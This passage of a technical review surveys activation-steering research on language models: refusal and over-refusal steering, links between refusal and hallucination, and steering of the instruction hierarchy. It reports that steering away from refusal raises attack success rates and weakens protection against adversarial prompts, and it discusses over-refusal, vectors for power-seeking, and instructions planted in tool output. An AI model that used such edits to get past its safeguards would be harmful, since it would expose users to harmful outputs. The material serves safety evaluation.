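This is the average squared change along all other feature directions, which Nguyen and colleagues call collateral damage. The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Since nobody has a complete list of a model's features, they estimate Σ as the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This gives a larger penalty to changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

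For example, let h = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 0, 0) and a = 0.6. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If another feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the rotation raises its component from 0 to 0.36. The activation (0.6, 0.66, −0.45) has the same component along d but leaves the other feature at 0, because 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.45 = 0. However, it lowers the second number from 1 to 0.66, while the rotation lowers it only to 0.8. If the second number also represents a feature and both features matter equally, the squared changes add up to 0.17 for the rotation and 0.11 for the alternative.

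The algorithm reaches such a point in small steps. At each step, it finds the direction in which the damage falls fastest, removes the part that would change the activation's length or its component along d, and moves the activation in the remaining direction. If Σ weights all directions equally, the result is the plain rotation.

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the damage score correlated with accuracy on each of six benchmarks more strongly than −0.9. This is encouraging, but any measure that grows with steering strength would probably correlate with accuracy too. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, activation addition lowered benchmark performance by 10 to 20% when it succeeded on 30 to 40% of prompts. Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded on fewer than 10% of prompts, consistent with the weak effect Vu and Nguyen found in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues report that in the best cases, COAST improved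 the success rate by 30% over Angular Steering, and accuracy by 20% over activation addition at the same success rate. COAST added 0.9 to 4% overhead to running the model.

These gains did not make the models safer. Nguyen and colleagues measured success by the attack success rate, which rises when a model complies with harmful requests, so the experiments appear to have steered models away from refusal. If a developer used COAST to increase refusal, it might preserve the model's arithmetic, but it would still cause over-refusal, because the requirement d·x = a gives harmless prompts the same component along the refusal direction as harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues consider their method independent of conditional steering, so a developer could in principle use a switch to choose which prompts to steer and COAST to choose the edit.

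## Steering against over-refusal

Developers may also want to steer in the opposite direction, so that a model answers harmless requests it would otherwise decline. Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé III tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. Most of their steered models answered more harmless requests, stayed fluent and still refused openly harmful requests. But every method made every model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which contain text meant to get around a model's safeguards.

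### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. When the target is over-refusal, the related behaviour is refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives shifted or adversarial prompts. For each part, they compute

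Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

where m is a score on which higher is better, so a large negative Δ indicates a side effect.

Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, most checked fluency or benchmark accuracy at best. Two examined control specificity, one only partly, and none examined robust specificity.

### Five methods in four small models

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma-2-2B, all instruction-tuned. Goyal and Daumé compared difference of means with four other methods:

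- A linear probe steers along a direction that a classifier finds, like Inference-Time Intervention.
- A supervised steering vector is optimised directly to make a set of example answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the objectives of the linear probe and the supervised vector.
- Partial orthogonalisation computes one direction for false refusals, f, and another for justified refusals, t. It subtracts some of their overlap and then uses projection removal on the result.

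If t has length 1, the direction that partial orthogonalisation removes is

w = f − λ(f·t)t

With λ = 1, w is perpendicular to t, so removing it should leave justified refusals mostly intact.

The harmless prompts came from PHTest, a set of requests that sound harmful but aren't. For the first four methods, the positive examples paired PHTest prompts and ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the negative examples paired PHTest prompts with refusals. In the main experiment, Goyal and Daumé also added harmful requests with refusals to the positive examples, to make the direction less likely to represent compliance in general. They call this explicit control.

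They used 256 training examples and another 100 to choose the settings that gave the largest gap between the share of harmless PHTest prompts answered and the share of harmful prompts answered. Each edit acted on one layer at one token position, which they expected to disturb other behaviour as little as possible.

### Less over-refusal and weaker protection

With difference of means and explicit control, the results before and after steering were:

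| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered, PHTest | 84% → 92% | 84% → 94% | 68% → 100% | 63% → 81% |
| Harmless prompts answered, OR-Bench | 43% → 58% | 52% → 86% | 64% → 95% | 35% → 54% |
| MMLU accuracy | 55% → 48% | 62% → 59% | 49% → 50% | 29% → 29% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 45% → 50% | 19% → 18% | 31% → 32% | 0% → 0% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 3.8 → 3.9 | 3.8 → 4.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 7.7 |
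| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% → 93% | 88% → 86% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 96% |
| Safe responses under adversarial prompts | 55% → 27% | 60% → 44% | 92% → 77% | 60% → 44% |

OR-Bench is a second set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, and it wasn't used to find the direction. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 classified responses as safe or unsafe. For the last row, Goyal and Daumé paired each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 adversarial texts, producing 2,500 prompts. These prompts aren't independent, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,500 independent prompts.

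Across the five methods, the share of safe responses under adversarial prompts fell by 19 to 30 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 5 to 18 in Qwen, 8 to 15 in Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma. The paper's text reports the drop for Llama 3.1 8B as 35 to 55%, relative to the unsteered level of 55%. The drops for adversarial prompts and openly harmful requests differed least in Llama 3.2 3B, which lost 8 points on both tests with the linear probe.

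Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods with the largest gains in helpfulness often lost the most protection. But greater willingness to answer can't explain every loss, because the supervised vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's answer rate on OR-Bench by 21 points and still reduced its protection by 19 points.

Explicit control made little difference to most methods. With difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points of protection with or without it. The supervised vector was an exception, which the paper does not discuss. With the control examples added, the vector reduced Qwen's protection by 5 points instead of 22, but the 36-point gain on OR-Bench disappeared, perplexity rose from 3.8 to about 16 and MMLU fell by 29 points. This may be because a single vector had to make answers more likely for some prompts and refusals more likely for others.

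### How strong the general checks were

Goyal and Daumé report no significant loss of fluency or general ability except with the supervised vector in Qwen. But with 500 questions per test, the 95% margin of error for a difference in MMLU accuracy is about ±6 points if the runs are independent. The 7-point loss in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore of borderline significance at best, and the test could easily have missed a loss of 3 or 4 points.

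GSM8K was an even weaker check because some unsteered scores were low. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 19% of the problems here, compared with 86% in a later study that also tested steering. Gemma scored 0%, so its score couldn't fall. Goyal and Daumé explain that Gemma often found the right answer but didn't write it in the required format, and that steering made little difference under more lenient grading. They did not otherwise test instruction following.

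The fluency check used only perplexity, which did not correlate with rated fluency in experiments by Macocco and colleagues. But Goyal and Daumé measured it on responses to ordinary instructions, where the common problem of stock refusals making text look fluent is less likely.

### Why openly harmful requests hide the loss

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its activation extends at least 3 units along the refusal direction. The activation extends 8 units for an openly harmful request, 4 for an alarming but harmless one, and 3.5 for a disguised harmful one. If steering subtracts 2 units from each, the openly harmful request is still at 6, so the model refuses it. The other two fall to 2 and 1.5, so the model answers both. A safety test of only openly harmful requests would show no change.

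Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations at layer 20 to look for this kind of overlap. Harmful requests with adversarial text lay close to harmless requests. This fits the explanation, though the plot showed only the two main directions of variation out of several thousand dimensions. Conditional methods could fail in a similar way if they use the same activations to determine when to steer.

### Faithfulness to a supplied text

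In the second use case, models ignored a text in the prompt and answered from memory, an error known as a faithfulness hallucination. For example, a model may have learned that Arkansas won the US college basketball championship in 1994, while the winner in the supplied text is Duke. Goyal and Daumé steered the models to give the text's answer even when it was false, which increased the text's source authority.

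For control specificity, they asked the same questions without a text. For robust specificity, they supplied a related but irrelevant text, such as one about the 1996 champion, and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. The ranges below cover all five methods:

| Model | Answer from the altered text | Correct without a text | Correct with an irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52–57% | 49% → 43–52% | 46% → 21–25% |
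| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 76–82% | 42% → 39–47% | 25% → 1–8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 60–67% | 32% → 25–32% | 22% → 4–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 63–69% | 18% → 14–20% | 14% → 1–4% |

The models became better at using the supplied text and could still answer from memory without it. But when the text was irrelevant, they lost about half or more of their correct answers. Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering made the models more likely to adopt misleading information. The score doesn't establish this directly, because it counts any response other than the original answer as wrong, even a reply that the text doesn't contain the answer, which is faithful to the text.

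MMLU scores changed by −5 to +7 points with every method except the supervised vector, which lowered the score by 27 points in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, ReFT-r1 raised perplexity from 3.8 to about 15, while MMLU rose by 1 point and GSM8K fell by 3. A possible loss of fluency would therefore not have shown up in accuracy tests alone.

### What fluency and accuracy scores leave out

Good scores for fluency and accuracy don't show that an intervention is safe, because the prompts used to measure them rarely give the model a reason to refuse. Partial orthogonalisation in Qwen reduced the share of safe responses to adversarial prompts by 12 points, but lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by only 2 points each. It also raised the share of safe responses to openly harmful requests by 5 points, so a developer who didn't test adversarial prompts might conclude that steering had made the model slightly safer.

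*Steering Externalities* (2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) also found that steering for benign purposes can weaken a model's safeguards.

The same problem arises when developers steer towards refusal. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested four steering methods meant to correct specific failures to refuse. MMLU scores could stay almost unchanged while the models began refusing many harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones in wording or structure. To detect both problems, a developer needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and harmful prompts that the model only just refuses.

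### Removing the component that weakens safety

Goyal and Daumé doubted that tuning a vector on known adversarial prompts would protect a model against new ones. In August 2026, Li and Kasneci, in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, reported a correction that did carry over to new kinds of adversarial prompt. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering (CAST), changes the vector itself. It is unrelated to conditional activation steering, also abbreviated CAST, which controls when a vector is added.

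The method learns a direction r and removes the projection onto r from the steering vector v instead of from the activations. It then rescales the result to the original length of v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 5).

The optimiser adjusts r to make refusal of harmful requests at least as likely as in the unsteered model, measured by typical refusal words in the first four tokens. Two constraints apply. Output probabilities on prompts that elicit the target behaviour must stay close to those under the original vector, and refusal of harmless prompts must not become more likely than without steering. The weight on each constraint rises while the vector violates it and falls once it is met.

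Li and Kasneci tested three vectors, for willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and confidence in the model's own language abilities. The table shows the average success rate of adversarial prompts at a steering strength of 1, and the share of the intended change in behaviour that remained, averaged over strengths of −1 and 1:

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Corrected vector | Intended effect kept |
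|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

The correction also worked on three kinds of adversarial prompt not used in the optimisation. Removing the usual refusal direction instead helped much less, leaving success rates of 33.6%, 18.8% and 10.8%. Li and Kasneci suggest that some effects exceeded 100% because the removed component partly worked against the target behaviour. Rescaling may also have contributed, since it enlarges the rest of the vector.

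Li and Kasneci checked instruction following with IFEval. Across the three models, three vectors and two steering directions, the corrected vectors changed the score by between −4.6 and +0.2 points relative to the unsteered model. The average loss was about 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for the original vectors. The correction did not repair other losses either. In Llama, the original vectors lowered GSM8K scores by 3 to 7 points, and the corrected ones lowered them by 4 to 7. Li and Kasneci report no measure of fluency.

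They also did not test a vector against over-refusal, where the intended effect may be harder to separate from the safety loss. Their results for Llama give some reason to doubt that the correction would preserve that effect. At a strength of 1, the original vectors happened to reduce refusal of harmless XSTest prompts by 5.6, 2.4 and 4.4 points. After the correction, two of these reductions almost vanished and the third shrank to 1.8 points. The optimisation was not designed to preserve them, so a version designed for over-refusal might do better.

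Without the constraint on false refusals, the vector for accepting correction raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 13 percentage points compared with the unsteered model. Without either constraint, the increase was 50 points. A developer has to repeat the optimisation for each vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three behaviours and removed this average from a sycophancy vector, they eliminated only about half of the safety loss.

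*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on over-refusal, but with a vector that increases refusal. It re-optimised the whole vector so that later activations matched those of the steered model on harmful prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original refusal vector lowered the share of harmless prompts answered in full from 56% to 38%, and the new one raised it to 61%. The original vector also cut the success rate of harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the new one raised it again to 27.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new vector restored less than half of the lost helpfulness and removed half of the safety gain.

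## Refusal steering and hallucination

A chat model can decline a question because the request is harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. If both kinds of refusal depend on the same activations, a developer who weakens the first may also weaken the second, so that the model guesses where it used to admit ignorance. Strengthening refusal could make the model withhold facts it knows. Measurements so far show a modest link between hallucination and removing refusal, but the main benchmark doesn't count abstentions separately from false answers.

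### Measuring the effect in both directions

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, built a benchmark that steers one behaviour and measures the changes in many others. They later renamed it SteeringSafety and extended it to three main models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all instruction-tuned. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias with five methods:

- **DIM** removes the projection onto a difference-of-means direction at every layer.
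- **ACE** also removes the projection, but only at one layer, and then restores the average value from the contrasting prompts.
- **CAA** adds a difference-of-means direction computed from multiple-choice prompts.
- **PCA** adds the main direction of variation among the activations.
- **LAT** adds the main direction of variation among differences between randomly paired activations, at several layers.

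The experiments steered refusal only towards compliance with harmful requests, so the results don't show what happens to hallucination when a developer strengthens refusal. They also steered hallucination only downwards.

The refusal test consists of 858 harmful prompts, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 evaluates the responses. Four tests measure hallucination. One has 1,000 factual questions based on Wikipedia, which the model has to answer from memory. In the other three, the questions come with a text that contradicts common knowledge (100 questions), contradicts itself (143) or doesn't contain the answer (231).

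To measure spillover, Siu and colleagues compare the score on each test before steering (y) and after it (y'). For n tests of behaviours they did not steer,

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (y' − y)²)

If one score falls by 3 points and another rises by 1, the entanglement is √((9 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.2 points, while the average change is −1 point. A later version of the paper also reports the share of the squared change that was harmful, which is 9/10 in this example.

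Averaged over the three models and five methods, the results included:

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour measured | Entanglement (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, removed | Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| | Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |
| | Social behaviours | 12.9 | 99% |
| Hallucination, reduced | Refusal | 0.8 | 70% |
| | Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% |
| | Social behaviours | 4.2 | 62% |

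The social behaviours include sycophancy and claims to have human traits. Removing refusal affected them about four times as much as it affected hallucination.

Part of the 3.2-point entanglement could be noise, because squaring makes random changes add up instead of cancelling out. If an edit changes 10% of the answers on each of the four hallucination tests, with gains and losses equally likely and the tests weighted equally, chance alone would produce an entanglement of about 2.4 points. But the harmful share would then be close to 50%, so the reported 72% suggests that removing refusal caused some additional hallucination.

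### Many of the edits barely changed refusal

The average also includes many edits that failed to remove refusal. To choose a layer and strength for each method, Siu and colleagues tested the candidates on separate validation prompts. With the best candidate, the models answered these shares of the harmful prompts:

| Model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 60.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
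| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 64.5% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | no usable direction | 54.2% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Only DIM and ACE successfully removed refusal. If the other three methods had no effect on hallucination, DIM and ACE would need an entanglement of about 5 points to produce the overall average of 3.2. That figure is a better estimate of how much successfully removing refusal affects hallucination, though it is an upper estimate because the other methods' weak edits probably changed a few answers too.

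One reason for the failures is that the benchmark rejects any direction that shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. In Gemma, every DIM direction failed this check. When Siu and colleagues dropped it, DIM made Gemma answer 72% of the harmful validation prompts. In Llama, the rate rose from 1.2% to 57.8% with LAT and from 6.6% to 52.4% with PCA. The standard results therefore describe steering that passed a check for side effects, and a developer who skips the check should expect more side effects.

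The check doesn't explain the failures in Qwen, where the three weak methods did no better without it. The steering strengths may have been too low. CAA, PCA and LAT used coefficients between −3 and 3 on a direction of length 1, which is a small change if the activations have lengths in the tens or hundreds.

Conditional steering seems to be a good way to protect factual answers while removing refusal. Siu and colleagues combined each method with the switch from conditional activation steering, which turns steering on or off depending on the prompt. With the switch, DIM made Qwen and Llama answer exactly as many harmful validation prompts as without it, and the switch separated these prompts from ordinary instructions almost perfectly. If the switch stays off for a question about a footballer's birthplace, steering can't change the answer. Across behaviours, conditional steering often reduced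 entanglement considerably with a slight loss of effectiveness.

The switch performed worse when the target was hallucination than when it was refusal. Its F1 score, which combines missed prompts and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.997 for refusal with DIM in Qwen and Llama. For hallucination on questions answered from memory, it was 0.95 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.78 in Gemma. This is unsurprising, since a factual question the model will get wrong looks much like any other harmless request.

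### Why steering against hallucination seemed to spare refusal

Steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points on average, but this is weak evidence that the two are independent, because the steering often had little effect on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was largely ineffective for questions answered from memory, and in Llama it did only slightly better. No method in any of the three models got more than 15% of the validation answers right. In Qwen2.5-3B, DIM made hallucination worse overall.

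The refusal test could also miss an increase in refusal. Under the weakest methods, the models answered only 1 or 2% of harmful prompts, so the unsteered rates were probably about as low. If steering against hallucination had made a model refuse more often in general, its score could have improved by a point or two at most. The benchmark has no alarming but harmless prompts to test for over-refusal.

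For the Wikipedia questions, the examples used to find the direction paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Another model wrote the incorrect answers, which were plausible alternatives rather than admissions of ignorance. The direction may therefore have little to do with whether a model answers or declines.

The questions with a supplied text are more relevant. In about half of the training examples for that direction, the text did not contain the answer. Siu and colleagues told another model to guess anyway when writing the bad examples, so part of the contrast was between declining and guessing. If declining to guess and declining to help with a crime used the same direction, steering towards fewer hallucinations should also increase refusal of harmful requests, but the test had almost no room to show such an increase.

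### Known names and the default answer

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside models that determines whether they attempt a factual question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that track whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. Some directions are active for known entities and others for unknown ones.

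Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The steering appeared to work by disrupting the attention in later layers that normally carries an entity's attributes to the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. *Do I Know This Entity?* suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. On that account, the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training teaches it to decline when the name is unfamiliar. The experiments show that these directions can cause a refusal or a hallucination, but not that every hallucination begins this way, since a model can know an entity well and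 still get a fact about it wrong.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the group stays active and the model declines to answer.

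The same mechanism could explain some confident mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall a correct title. In this account, hallucination and refusal are two outcomes of one decision, so an edit that weakens the default refusal would make the model guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

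### Partial overlap with refusal of harm

The "can't answer" features may not take part in refusing harmful requests. The two kinds of refusal have different triggers, since a question about an obscure athlete is harmless and a model may be able to give accurate instructions for making a weapon. They could still share later steps, such as those that produce an apology. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces refusal of harmful requests in a separate case study, and the entity experiments concern factual questions, so neither establishes that both kinds of refusal use the same components.

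Joad and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they included declining unanswerable questions among the kinds of refusal they compared. The directions for these kinds of refusal were related but not identical, and removing the safety direction left many of the other refusals in place. This fits partial overlap better than a single shared mechanism or two independent ones, at least in the small models they tested.

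If a harm direction and the direction for not knowing have a cosine of 0.5, typical of the pairs compared in Gemma, removing the harm direction could turn only borderline abstentions into answers. Suppose an activation lies entirely along the direction for not knowing, and the model declines whenever the component along that direction is at least 4. Removing the harm direction lowers this component by 0.5², or a quarter. An activation at 10 falls to 7.5, and the model still declines. An activation at 5 falls to 3.75, so the model answers a question it used to decline. This could produce a few more false answers without a general collapse in factual accuracy, roughly the size of effect SteeringSafety found.

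Work on fine-tuning also points to overlap between refusal and hallucination features. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) attributes a trade-off between truthfulness and refusal to the suppression of refusal-related information. It proposes using a sparse autoencoder to separate the two kinds of features, then preserving the refusal subspace (the set of directions that carry refusal) during fine-tuning. The paper reports that this maintained safety without increasing hallucination.

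If the remedy works as described, the features can't be identical, because identical features couldn't be separated. But fine-tuning changes the weights and can alter many mechanisms at once, so a developer can't assume that activation steering would cause the same trade-off, or that protecting the same subspace would prevent it.

### The drop in TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores but barely changed most other benchmark scores. They suggested that this is because TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. A direct test would compare the drop on these questions with the drop on TruthfulQA questions about less sensitive subjects, such as nutrition. If the explanation is right, most of the drop should come from the sensitive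 questions.

SteeringSafety provides indirect evidence that sensitive subjects aren't the whole explanation. Its hallucination questions aren't selected for such subjects, yet removing refusal affected performance on them more than it affected reasoning. However, the hallucination score combines recall with the use of a supplied text, so it doesn't show how much of the change was a loss of factual accuracy.

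The benchmark also includes TruthfulQA itself, as a choice between a true statement and a false one. Siu and colleagues report that steering changed scores on this test and on reasoning relatively little for most models, methods and behaviours. They group TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model distorts a text when rephrasing it. Removing refusal changed scores on this pair by 6.6 points on average, but improvements made up 70% of the squared change. These results therefore don't suggest a general decline in truthfulness, though gains in faithful rephrasing could be offsetting a loss on TruthfulQA.

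The subject-matter explanation would also be more convincing if it predicted whether steering would raise or lower the TruthfulQA score. A benchmark close to refusal in subject matter might be sensitive to any edit along the refusal direction, but that doesn't explain why the score fell when O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal in Phi-3 Mini.

Another possibility is that removing refusal makes models more agreeable, which can lower TruthfulQA scores without any loss of knowledge. Siu and colleagues found notable effects on sycophancy, which fits this idea. Researchers could test it by asking for the same facts in neutral questions that don't invite a false belief, and seeing whether the drop in scores disappears.

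### Three outcomes behind one accuracy score

Accuracy alone can't show whether refusal steering caused hallucination, because it combines three changes that matter differently to a user: more false answers, fewer abstentions, and more abstentions on questions the model could have answered correctly.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Without steering, it answers those 60 correctly, guesses wrongly on 15 of the others and declines the remaining 25. The table compares this with two hypothetical edits:

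| Outcome | Unsteered | Refusal removed | Refusal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| False answers | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Justified abstentions | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy when it answers | 80% | 63% | 83% |

Removing refusal leaves accuracy at 60% but more than doubles false answers, from 15 to 35. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss this side effect. Strengthening refusal makes the model withhold 10 answers it would otherwise get right.

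Accuracy among attempted questions would reveal the first problem but not the second. It rises to 83% when refusal gets stronger, and a model that answered only its easiest question could score 100%. The number of false answers has the same weakness, since a model that declines every question gives none. A developer therefore needs all four counts.

The Wikipedia test in SteeringSafety doesn't appear to distinguish these outcomes. A judge model labels each response correct, incorrect or unverifiable, with no label for an abstention. The benchmark then reports the share of responses that don't count as hallucinations. If "I don't know" is labeled incorrect or unverifiable, the first two columns of the example would get the same score. Human raters agreed with the judge on 93% of 100 sampled outputs, but that doesn't show that the labels distinguish admitting ignorance from inventing an answer.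 Some of the 3.2-point change could come from needless abstentions, although that seems unlikely when the edit removes refusal.

Under standard steering, about two thirds of Llama's responses to SteeringSafety's political questions were not one of the allowed options, so Siu and colleagues scored whichever option had the higher probability. This is a sensible way to measure political leaning, but it hides any abstentions. On TruthfulQA, at most 0.2% of any model's responses were invalid, so open abstentions could not have affected that score much.

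It also helps to compare the model's answers to each question before and after the edit. In the example, all 20 additional false answers replace abstentions, so the model has become more willing to guess without losing knowledge. If they had replaced correct answers, the edit would have damaged recall or made the model defer to a wrong source. Making the model less willing to guess might prevent the false answers that replaced abstentions, but it wouldn't restore lost knowledge.

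Needless abstentions are the hardest to count because an abstention doesn't show whether the model could have answered. An evaluator can check whether the unsteered model answered the same question correctly. If both versions decline, the evaluator can ask again and tell the model to give its best guess. This works better with open questions, where a blind guess is rarely right.

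## Steering which instructions have authority

Models often fail to follow the instruction hierarchy of system prompt, user and tool output. Steering may restore the hierarchy by giving one part of the prompt more authority or another part less. The part that loses authority usually contains something the model still needs, such as the user's question or the facts in an email, so the main risk is that the model ignores this along with the unwanted instruction.

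### A vector meant to favour the system prompt

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B follow its system prompt more closely by using a kind of authority that already influenced the model. Each input contained two contradictory constraints. In some inputs, the system prompt set one and the user set the other. In others, the user's message contained both and attributed one to a majority and the other to a minority.

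Zeng measured how much the words of each constraint contributed to the score of the first token in the response. The majority's constraint contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71% of prompts, but the system prompt's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5%.

The steering vector was the average layer 12 activation at the last prompt token for the majority prompts, minus the same average for the system–user prompts. Zeng hoped adding it would make the model treat the system prompt more like a majority.

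To test this, Zeng asked a model for the capital of China under two contradictory length limits. In the first version, the system prompt required fewer than 5 words and the user message required at least 30. The second version swapped the limits. A vector that made the model favour the system prompt would shorten the answer in the first version and lengthen it in the second. Zeng's vector shortened the answer in both versions.

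A similar test counted uses of the word "like" in an explanation of linear regression. At a steering strength of 8, the model wrote it 20 times when the system prompt required at least 10 uses. When the system prompt required fewer than 2 uses and the user demanded at least 10, the model wrote it 339 times.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of the speaker's role. The published responses support a weaker claim, because much of the apparent obedience could be a loss of fluency. In the first length test, the answer at a strength of 7 had 29 words, one fewer than the user asked for and far more than the system prompt allowed. The answers at 8 and 10 had nine words each, which also broke both limits, and the answer at 10 was "I is a fascinating city known at the West." The 339 uses of "like" came from one phrase repeated in a loop.

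Steering with random vectors of the same norm adds to this doubt, because it also shortened the answer at high strengths when the user wanted a long one, though less regularly. When the user wanted a short answer, random steering left it at about one word. Zeng acknowledges that the steering vector's effects partly resemble those of random perturbations.

The steering vector may have been unlikely to transfer from majorities to system prompts. Zeng trained linear classifiers to predict which constraint the model would obey, and the directions they found for system–user conflicts were almost perpendicular to those for social conflicts. The two sets of prompts also differed in layout, so the vector may partly encode whether both constraints appear in the same message. The experiment used only a few test prompts and had no benchmark scores, so its results are suggestive at best.

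Steering did make one response clearly worse for the user. The system prompt allowed only French, and the user wanted a blog post in English. Without steering, the model apologised in English and then wrote the post in French. With mild steering, it apologised and offered to write the post, but didn't write it.

### Amplifying the system prompt inside attention

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, introduced a more direct method called V-Steer. It edits the vectors that attention passes from earlier tokens to later ones. Each earlier token t supplies a value vector vₜ, and attention adds these up with weights aₜ:

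o = Σ aₜvₜ

V-Steer multiplies the value vectors of the system prompt's constraint by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting constraint by 0.25. A system prompt constraint with a total weight of 0.2 would then count as if its weight were 0.7, and a user constraint with a total weight of 0.6 would count as if its weight were 0.15. The method rescales what each passage already contributes instead of using a fixed steering direction. It makes the edit once, after the model has read the prompt, so it barely slows down the response.

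Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. V-Steer edits only the heads in which the user's constraint contributes more to the first token of the response than the system prompt does. When Zeng and colleagues edited every head in Llama 3.1 8B, the model followed the system prompt about as often, but looping text appeared in 0.29% of responses, compared with 0.02% when they edited only the selected heads.

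On Control Illusion, a benchmark of contradictory constraints, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt in 4 to 18% of conflicts without steering and in 70 to 92% with it. When the system prompt included an instruction to always follow the constraint instead of steering being used, they followed it in at most 32% of conflicts.

On IHEval, a broader benchmark of the instruction hierarchy, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score under conflict from 11% to 38%. Adding a prompt that explained the hierarchy raised the score to 48%. V-Steer alone did not help against instructions planted in tool output, where the score stayed at 0%.

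### The cost to the user's request

When the system prompt and the user agree, steering should ideally change nothing. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on IHEval, and the average score fell from 55.6% to 53.6%. The model scored 8% or less on two of the nine tests even without steering, so those scores had little room to fall. The other seven fell by an average of 2.6 points. Most of that loss came from two safety tests, which fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points, while the other five rose or fell by about 3 points.

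This test probably understates the cost in ordinary use, because the researchers told V-Steer where each constraint was. Most requests contain no competing constraint to locate. A simpler version therefore amplifies the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, including the question. Its cost depends on how strongly it suppresses the user:

| Multiplier for the user's message | System prompt obeyed in conflicts | MMLU accuracy |
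|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.8% | 66.1% |
| 1 (only the system message amplified) | 42.5% | 64.2% |
| 0.75 | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| 0.25 (default) | 82.9% | 57.6% |

Mild suppression raised obedience by 18 points without further lowering MMLU accuracy. The default setting raised obedience by another 22 points but lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 7 points, the IFEval score by 2.3 and accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 1.9. The MMLU questions were in the user's message, so the method weakened the text that the model had to answer.

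The same problem can appear when instructions conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the simple version lowered the score on IHEval's task-execution tests, which it was meant to raise, from 38.1% to 15.4%. Suppressing only the conflicting words raised the score to 45.5%. A developer would therefore want to locate those words, but an automatic search based on attention patterns worked poorly. In one setting with Llama, the method using this search achieved 34% obedience, compared with 83% for the simple version.

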